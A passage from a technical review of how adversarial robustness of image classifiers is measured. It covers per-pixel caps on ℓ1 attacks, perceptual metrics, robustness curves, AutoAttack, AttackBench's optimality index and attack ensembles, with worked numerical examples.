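The team selected caps that kept at least 95% of an attack's success. The main finding is that a cap of at most 32/255 met this requirement in all 18 settings, across every network and attack. The median attack kept 97% of its success, which is unsurprising given the requirement, while its peak change fell by 80% and its effective support nearly tripled. Requiring 99% instead raised the median cap from 8/255 to 32/255.

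In two settings, the capped attack succeeded more often than the uncapped one. This could not happen if both searches were perfect, because every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it. On ViT-B/16, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped search missed many perturbations that would have worked. The chosen cap of 4/255 kept 106% of the uncapped success rate, but only 85% of the 78.8% rate.

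More computation reduced a similar anomaly on ResNet-50. With one run on 700 images, APGD did 4 percentage points better with a cap of 64/255 than without one. With five runs, the gap was 2 points. The published percentages therefore depend on the particular searches used, and may understate how much the cap would weaken the best possible attack.

### Equal totals, and clipping afterwards

A capped perturbation could have a lower peak simply because it uses less of the budget. To rule this out, the team ran the uncapped attack on the same image for each successful capped perturbation from APGD and SLIDE, using that perturbation's ℓ1 norm as the budget. For APGD on CIFAR-10, the median peak was 0.063 with the cap and 0.306 without it, and the effective support was 90 with the cap and 37 without it. On ImageNet, the peak was 0.016 with the cap and 0.457 without it, and the effective support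 was 1,770 with the cap and 215 without it. SLIDE showed smaller differences in the same direction.

Once the totals match, much of this difference follows from the cap itself. If no change is larger than c, the sum of the squares is at most c times the sum of the absolute changes, so

effective support ≥ ‖δ‖₁ / c

A total of 20 with a cap of 4/255 therefore requires an effective support of at least 1,275. The experiment shows that the attacks could spread their changes this widely and still succeed.

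Clipping a finished perturbation works much less well than applying the cap throughout the search. In the example above, the ordinary ℓ1 projection of (5, 2, 1, 0) is (3.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Clipping it to the cap of 2 gives (2, 0.5, 0, 0), which leaves 1.5 of the budget unused. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, APGD succeeded on 46.7% of images with clipping and 92.2% with the cap applied throughout. For FMN, the figures were 3.8% and 91.9%. FMN's success rate probably drops more because it searches for a point barely across the boundary, so removing a little of the perturbation restores the original label.

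### Adversarially trained networks

Results were mixed for networks trained to resist perturbations. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 perturbations, APGD kept 97% of its success with a cap of 32/255. On one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together, both APGD and SLIDE needed a cap of 64/255. On two networks trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, APGD kept less than 95% of its success under every cap the team tried.

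One likely reason is that ℓ∞ training makes a network better at withstanding small changes to every value, so large changes to a few values fool it more easily. SLIDE's results don't fully fit this explanation, since its success rate on the ImageNet network didn't fall with a cap of 4/255. But SLIDE had succeeded on only 44 of the 731 images (6%) without the cap, and with a success rate that low, we can't infer much about how the best attack would spread its changes.

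### Learned image distances

Shirian and colleagues also measured their ImageNet perturbations with LPIPS and DISTS, two distances that compare images using the internal features of a neural network. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS and a dataset of 484,000 human judgments. For most of these judgments, people saw an image patch with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original.

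*Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022), a survey, gives the formula for LPIPS. The metric passes both images through a network and compares their features at every position, multiplying each feature's difference by a weight, then squaring and adding the results. It averages these sums over positions in each layer and adds the averages across layers. For example, if the features at a position are (0.6, 0.8) for one image and (0.8, 0.6) for the other, and the weights are 1 and 0.5, that position contributes 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to the human judgments.

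On ResNet-50, the chosen caps reduced the median LPIPS by 68% for APGD, 38% for FMN and 26% for SLIDE. DISTS fell by 62%, 33% and 18%. The reductions remained when the team compared only images on which an attack had succeeded both with and without the cap. The choice of attack also mattered, since FMN's LPIPS without a cap (0.0041) was lower than APGD's with one (0.0049).

These reductions don't prove that people would notice the perturbations less. Nobody showed the images to people, and neither distance has an agreed value below which a change becomes invisible, so the capped and uncapped perturbations might both be invisible or both be easy to spot. The human judgments behind LPIPS cover noise, blur, warping, compression and the output of image-processing networks. Zhang and colleagues do not list adversarial perturbations among these distortions, and an attack designed to disturb one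 network's features may affect another network's features differently from human vision.

Even on ordinary distortions, LPIPS matches human judgments imperfectly. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) reports that the features of a plain AlexNet classifier matched human ratings of images with Gaussian blur slightly better than LPIPS did. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether a good perceptual measure needs deep features.

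SSIM, an older formula for image similarity, would not solve the problem either. Sharif and colleagues found that it gave 0.89 out of 1 for photographs of two different animals, but only 0.77 for one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it. It gave 0.36 for the rotated horse and its original. They recommend testing with people as well.

Such tests could also settle whether a perturbation is harder to notice when its peaks are smaller, as Shirian and colleagues suggest, or when it changes few pixels, as Imtiaz and colleagues argue. The SAIF team call the changes made with their mask imperceptible at 255 brightness levels, whereas without it the attack changed every colour value and they found the result noticeable even at 10 levels. Their evidence is a set of example images, though, and they admit that changes are slightly visible on plain surfaces such as a beige couch.

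### The case for plain norms

Norms have practical advantages even if they do not match human vision. Everyone who computes the ℓ2 distance between two images gets the same answer, while an LPIPS value depends on the network and weights used to compute it. Goodfellow calls norms convenient to implement and to study mathematically, although he also shows where they fail. He treats them as a way to extend a known label to nearby images, which requires only that the label stay correct within the chosen distance.

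Norms also make proofs easier. The balls of a norm are nested, so a verifier can find the largest safe radius by binary search. With dual norms, the same calculation works for many kinds of perturbation, and *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) uses them to extend its analysis to every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. A limit on LPIPS would be much harder to verify, because the verifier would have to bound the features of a second network as well as the classifier's scores.

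Adding a cap keeps most of these advantages. For a fixed budget, a looser cap allows every perturbation that a tighter one allows, and the worst case for a linear classifier is still easy to calculate. For example, the four-input classifier with weights (3, 4, −1, 2) might have a margin of 3.8 and face an ℓ1 budget of 1. Without a cap, an attack can use the whole budget on the second input, which lowers the margin by 4 and changes the label. With a cap of 0.5, the strongest attack changes the first two inputs by 0.5 each. This lowers the margin by only 3.5, so the label is provably safe.

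## From 2019: robustness curves and the comparison of attacks

A minimum-norm attack returns one distance per input, so assessing a model requires summarizing the distances over a whole test set. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged them in 2015. A robustness curve keeps more of the information by plotting the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly against the permitted perturbation size ε.

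### From distances to a curve

Suppose a model classifies four inputs correctly and their distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The curve starts at 100%, drops to 75% at ε = 1, to 50% at 2, to 25% at 3 and to zero at 4. The area under it is 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.5, which is also the mean distance. The area always equals the mean distance, because each of n inputs adds a strip of height 1/n whose length is its distance. An input that the model misclassifies before any perturbation adds nothing.

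Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing results at a single ε with these curves. (They plot the error, so their curves rise.) They also asked whether the choice of norm changes a curve's shape. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the curve. With weights (3, 4), for example, the ℓ2 curve is the ℓ∞ curve stretched by 7/5. For a curved boundary, the shape can change too. They placed points around a parabola, all at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from it. The ℓ2 curve jumps at ε = 1, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves for the same points change in several steps.

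### Curves that cross

A second model has a distance of 2.5 for all four inputs, so its mean distance is also 2.5. At ε = 1.5 it is robust on every input and the first model on 75%. At ε = 3.5 it is robust on none and the first model on 25%. Either model can look better, depending on the ε the tester picks.

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found such reversals among small CIFAR-10 networks published by other researchers. The table gives the networks' remaining accuracy at three ℓ∞ limits.

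| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | **62%** | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | **43%** | **27%** |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. It is last by only one percentage point, but it goes from 5 points ahead of the robust loss to 19 points behind, a change far too large to dismiss.

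Checking a few more values of ε helps in practice but doesn't guarantee that the same classifier is more robust at the values left unchecked. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two finite lists of ε values with none in common, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every value in the first list and the other at every value in the second. Of 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for only one value of ε.

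A full curve can also show that a model has adapted to its test. Two of the networks were trained on MNIST and on pictures of clothing, with perturbations limited to 0.1. The slopes of their curves changed at about 0.1, perhaps because training had pushed the decision boundary only just past that limit.

Someone still has to decide which part of the curve matters, and Risse and colleagues suggest looking at the smallest distance between two images of different classes. In ℓ∞ it was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. A CIFAR-10 classifier must start trading accuracy for robustness at half that distance, or about 0.135, rather than at about 0.25 as they conclude, because the point midway between the two closest images is within 0.135 of both and can have only one label. For traffic signs the limit is 0.035, so an ε of 0.3, a common choice for MNIST, would make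 no sense there.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench: one limit for every model

The most widely used evaluation nevertheless fixes ε. AutoAttack and the public leaderboard RobustBench both date from 2020. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of APGD with different losses, FAB, and Square, a random search that uses only the network's scores. On CIFAR-10, ε is 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. On ImageNet, it is 40, 3 and 4/255. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy after attack, in ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

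The case for this practice is strong. A team testing its own defence can, even in good faith, choose attack settings that favour it. AutoAttack has no settings to choose, so every model gets the same test and readers can compare results across papers. Using a fixed limit also shows how many inputs withstand any perturbation of a stated size. Weak models take less computation to test, because an image needs no further attacks once one has succeeded. The published averages imply close to 10,000 queries for an image that survives all four attacks, but about 200 per image for a model with no surviving images.

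*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) instead recommends plotting accuracy against ε until accuracy reaches zero. With a minimum-norm attack, the tester only has to sort the distances to draw this curve. With a fixed-budget attack, a binary search on ε for each input avoids some of the repeated runs. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise argues that results at chosen limits may not reflect a classifier's full behaviour, and it adds a second curve of accuracy against the number of attack steps.

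The curve also helps to detect broken attacks. Accuracy should never rise as ε grows, and it should eventually reach zero. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attack can turn any image into a uniform grey, so if a classifier still does better than guessing at that limit, the attack has failed.

Carlini and colleagues also advise combining attacks input by input instead of reporting the best single attack, and this advice became the basis of the later benchmarks. Suppose one attack finds distances of 1, 2, 4 and 5 for the four inputs, and another finds 3, 4, 3 and 4. At ε = 3.5, each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%. Taking the smaller distance for each input gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, which leaves an accuracy of 25%.

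### AttackBench: scoring the attacks

If measured distances depend so much on the search, the searches need testing too. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) compared 102 implementations of about twenty gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of those implementations on four ImageNet networks.

Every attack gets 2,000 queries per image, counting both forward and backward passes. The benchmark wraps the network in a program that counts queries and records the smallest label-changing perturbation seen during the run, since some implementations return their last perturbation instead of their best. When the queries run out, the program returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but gets no further information. Attacks with a fixed perturbation budget ε run ten times with different values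 of ε, all within the same 2,000 queries. The search for ε starts by doubling or halving it, then bisects.

For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest distance that any attack found. These distances form the curve of an imaginary best attack. The optimality index then compares areas:

index = (ρ₀ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ₀ε₀ − area under the best curve)

Here ρ₀ is the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest ε at which the best curve reaches zero. Both areas extend only to ε₀. The paper has the accuracy at ε₀ in place of ρ₀, evidently by mistake, since the best curve is zero there. An attack that always finds the best distance scores 1, and one that finds nothing below ε₀ scores 0.

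For the attack that finds distances of 1, 2, 4 and 5 when the best are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the accuracy ρ₀ is 1 and ε₀ is 4. The area under the best curve is 2.5. The area under the attack's curve is measured only up to 4, so the distance of 5 counts as 4 and the area is (1 + 2 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.75. The index is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5) = 0.83.

The index depends heavily on the most robust image. Adding a fifth input for which both the best distance and the attack's distance are 40 leaves the attack's errors on the other inputs unchanged, but raises ε₀ to 40 and the index to 29.6/30, or 0.99. Bosman and colleagues found that distances often have a long upper tail, so an index of 0.99 does not mean that an attack's distances are within 1% of the best.

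The next table gives the index, averaged over networks and multiplied by 100. PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that alternately updates the perturbation and the penalty. Targeted APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. BIM repeats the fast gradient sign step. The names in brackets are software libraries.

| Norm | Highest on CIFAR-10 | Highest on ImageNet | A low score on CIFAR-10 |
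|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | σ-zero, 99.8 | PDPGD (AdvLib), 39.3 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 98.0 | APGD (ART), 25.6 |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9 | DDN, at least 98.1 | BIM (ART), 22.6 |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6 | Targeted APGD, 99.2 | Brendel–Bethge (Foolbox), 32.0 |

APGD scores surprisingly high for an attack designed for a fixed ε. With a search over ε added, it matched DDN in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, so the quality of an attack's steps matters more than whether it is a fixed-budget or minimum-norm attack. Nearly all the leading attacks also rescale the gradient, so that its length does not determine the step size, and take shorter steps as the run goes on.

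APGD also appears in the last column, because two versions of the same algorithm can perform very differently. In ℓ1, the original version scored 90.9 and the one in the ART library about 26. ART restarts the attack five times by default and the original runs it once, so ART's version used up its queries before it had tried smaller values of ε. On ImageNet, the original scored only 36.2 in ℓ2 and 39.1 in ℓ∞, compared with 95.9 and 97.0 for the version in the AdvLib library. Cinà and colleagues point out that these two versions use different default losses. That may not be the whole explanation, since they scored about the same on CIFAR-10.

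Other programs failed. The original Brendel–Bethge program crashes unless every image in a batch has a wrong label after the first step. The DeepFool program in TorchAttacks can try to access a class that doesn't exist, and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashes during its projection. Foolbox's Brendel–Bethge attack ran, but in ℓ∞ it changed the label of only 43% of CIFAR-10 images, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. By the 2019 guidelines, that result alone shows that something is wrong with the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) therefore urges testers to audit an implementation before trusting a robustness figure based on it.

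Giving every attack the same budget makes the comparison fair, but the results apply only to that budget. The Carlini–Wagner attack usually runs up to 10,000 steps for each value of its constant c, whereas the benchmark limited the whole search to 2,000 queries. An attack with a low score therefore performs poorly within that limit but might still find small perturbations in a longer run. The benchmark also uses default settings for the other attacks, as most testers do, although careful tuning could change their ranking.

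### Choosing attacks that complement one another

No attack in AttackBench scored 100, so for every attack, another did better on at least some images. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues based a method for building ensembles of attacks on this. They started with seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of APGD that adjusts ε during a single run. The attacks can run from several random starting points, or aim at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. Running all of these combinations would take far too long, so the method divides a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image among the runs.

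It does so greedily, starting with no attacks. At each step, it calculates how much each permitted increase in the queries for one run would raise the ensemble's average index per extra query, and makes the increase with the largest gain. It stops when the queries run out or no increase helps.

The four-input example shows why this differs from picking the attacks with the highest scores. The attack that finds 1, 2, 4 and 5 scores 0.83. An attack that finds 1, 2, 4 and 4 also scores 0.83, but adding it gains nothing. The attack that finds 3, 4, 3 and 4 scores only 0.33, yet adding it raises the ensemble's score to 1. The same happens in the real ℓ2 ensembles, where DDN gets no queries despite having the highest ℓ2 score in AttackBench.

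Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. The average index differed by less than 0.4 points out of 100 between the two groups, so the choice of attacks carried over to new models. The table gives the number of held-out models, out of 13, on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack, first by the index for the whole curve and then by the accuracy left at AutoAttack's ε.

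| Norm | Curve, 4,000 queries | Curve, 8,000 | Curve, 12,000 | Fixed ε, 4,000 | Fixed ε, 8,000 | Fixed ε, 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The gain is clearest in ℓ2. At the fixed ε, the ensemble with 12,000 queries reduced accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. It reduced one ImageNet model's accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack, which had therefore overstated that model's robustness by almost a third.

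In ℓ∞, where most robustness research takes place, AutoAttack is still slightly better at its own limit. Four of the ensemble's five results there are ties, and the differences average 0.2 points and reach 0.9 at most. AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version to compare with, but the ℓ0 ensemble with 12,000 queries scored between 98.1 and 99.8 on every held-out model.

Comparing attacks by their curves is less exact than comparing them at a fixed ε. AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve lies below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it was. This can't explain the gap in ℓ2, where the average index was 99.6 for the ensemble and 97.1 for AutoAttack, but it could affect the gap in ℓ∞, where the averages were 99.6 and 99.2.

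AutoAttack also uses queries more efficiently when only one ε matters. In ℓ1 it never used more than 3,682 queries per image on the held-out models, and the ensemble with 4,000 queries matched it on only two of them. However, the ensemble's queries produce the whole curve, while AutoAttack must run again for every new ε.

### Ranking models without choosing ε

A ranking of models at one perturbation limit can change at another. Scionis and colleagues repeated AutoAttack's ranking at ten values of ε. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and in ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of these moves must come from the ends of the range, where accuracies are close together and a small difference can shift a model several places.

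To avoid choosing ε, they propose a defence index, which divides the area under a model's curve by the area under the curve of an imaginary best model. For each image, the imaginary model has the largest distance that any model in the collection achieves. Of the two models whose curves crossed, one had distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other had 2.5 for every image. The best distances are therefore 2.5, 2.5, 3 and 4, which have a mean of 3. Both real models have a mean of 2.5, so both score 2.5/3 = 0.83.

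The area is the mean distance and the divisor is the same for every model, so this ranking is identical to a ranking by mean distance. The defence index therefore ranks models by the same kind of average that DeepFool reported, computed with much stronger attacks but just as sensitive to a few very robust images. In the example, the two models tie even though one fails on a quarter of the inputs at ε = 1 and the other fails on none.

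The two kinds of ranking can put different models first. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, one CIFAR-10 model by Gowal and colleagues withstood the ensemble with 12,000 queries on 66.7% of the images, while two other models did so on 67.9% and 67.8%. The Gowal model still had the highest defence index, at 87.7 compared with 83.8 and 83.7, so its curve must lie above theirs at some other limits. Someone who cared only about robustness at 8/255 would choose one of the other two.

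Differences between norms are much larger. The table gives the defence index, multiplied by 100, for five CIFAR-10 models trained against different perturbations.

| Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | **72.2** | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |
| ℓ1 | 63.4 | **81.9** | 73.9 | 43.3 |
| ℓ2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | **82.0** | 54.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | **87.7** |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 |

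The figures in bold are also the highest among all 20 models. The Gowal model, which leads in ℓ∞, is 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. Neither a leaderboard for ℓ∞ alone nor an average over the four norms would show this.

### A best that depends on the collection

Both indices compare an attack with the best results from a collection of attacks, which may be far from the true minimum distances. If the true minimum distances in the four-input example were 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and every attack in the collection missed them, the attack that finds 1, 2, 4 and 5 would still score 0.83. An attack's score can also fall when someone adds a better attack to the collection.

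The danger is greatest when all the attacks share a weakness. Some networks looked robust under PGD until Chen and Gu tested them with RayS. On those networks, a collection of attacks like PGD could have found nearly the same wrong distances, and each attack would have got an excellent score. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their collection contains only gradient-based attacks and can't faithfully evaluate models with masked gradients. AutoAttack at least includes Square, which needs no gradients. Carlini and colleagues go further and recommend at least one label-only attack and, above all, an attack that the tester designs for the particular defence, because existing attacks and their default settings come from tests on earlier defences.

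Another problem with the defence index is that its imaginary best model is built from the largest measured distance for each image, which tends to come from the cases in which the attacks did worst. A model with masked gradients would get large measured distances, a high index and a large influence on the other models' scores.

Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an older model's curve after 12,000, since more queries can only lower the new model's curve. This is a sound rule for saving computation, but it doesn't prove that the older model is more robust, because a stronger attack could lower that model's curve too.

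Even if computed from exact distances, the curve would not show in which directions the label changes or how the changed pixels are arranged. Two models can have the same ℓ2 curve even though random noise changes the label far more often in one than in the other. They can also have the same ℓ0 curve even though one is vulnerable to changes in a patch of pixels and the other only to scattered changes.
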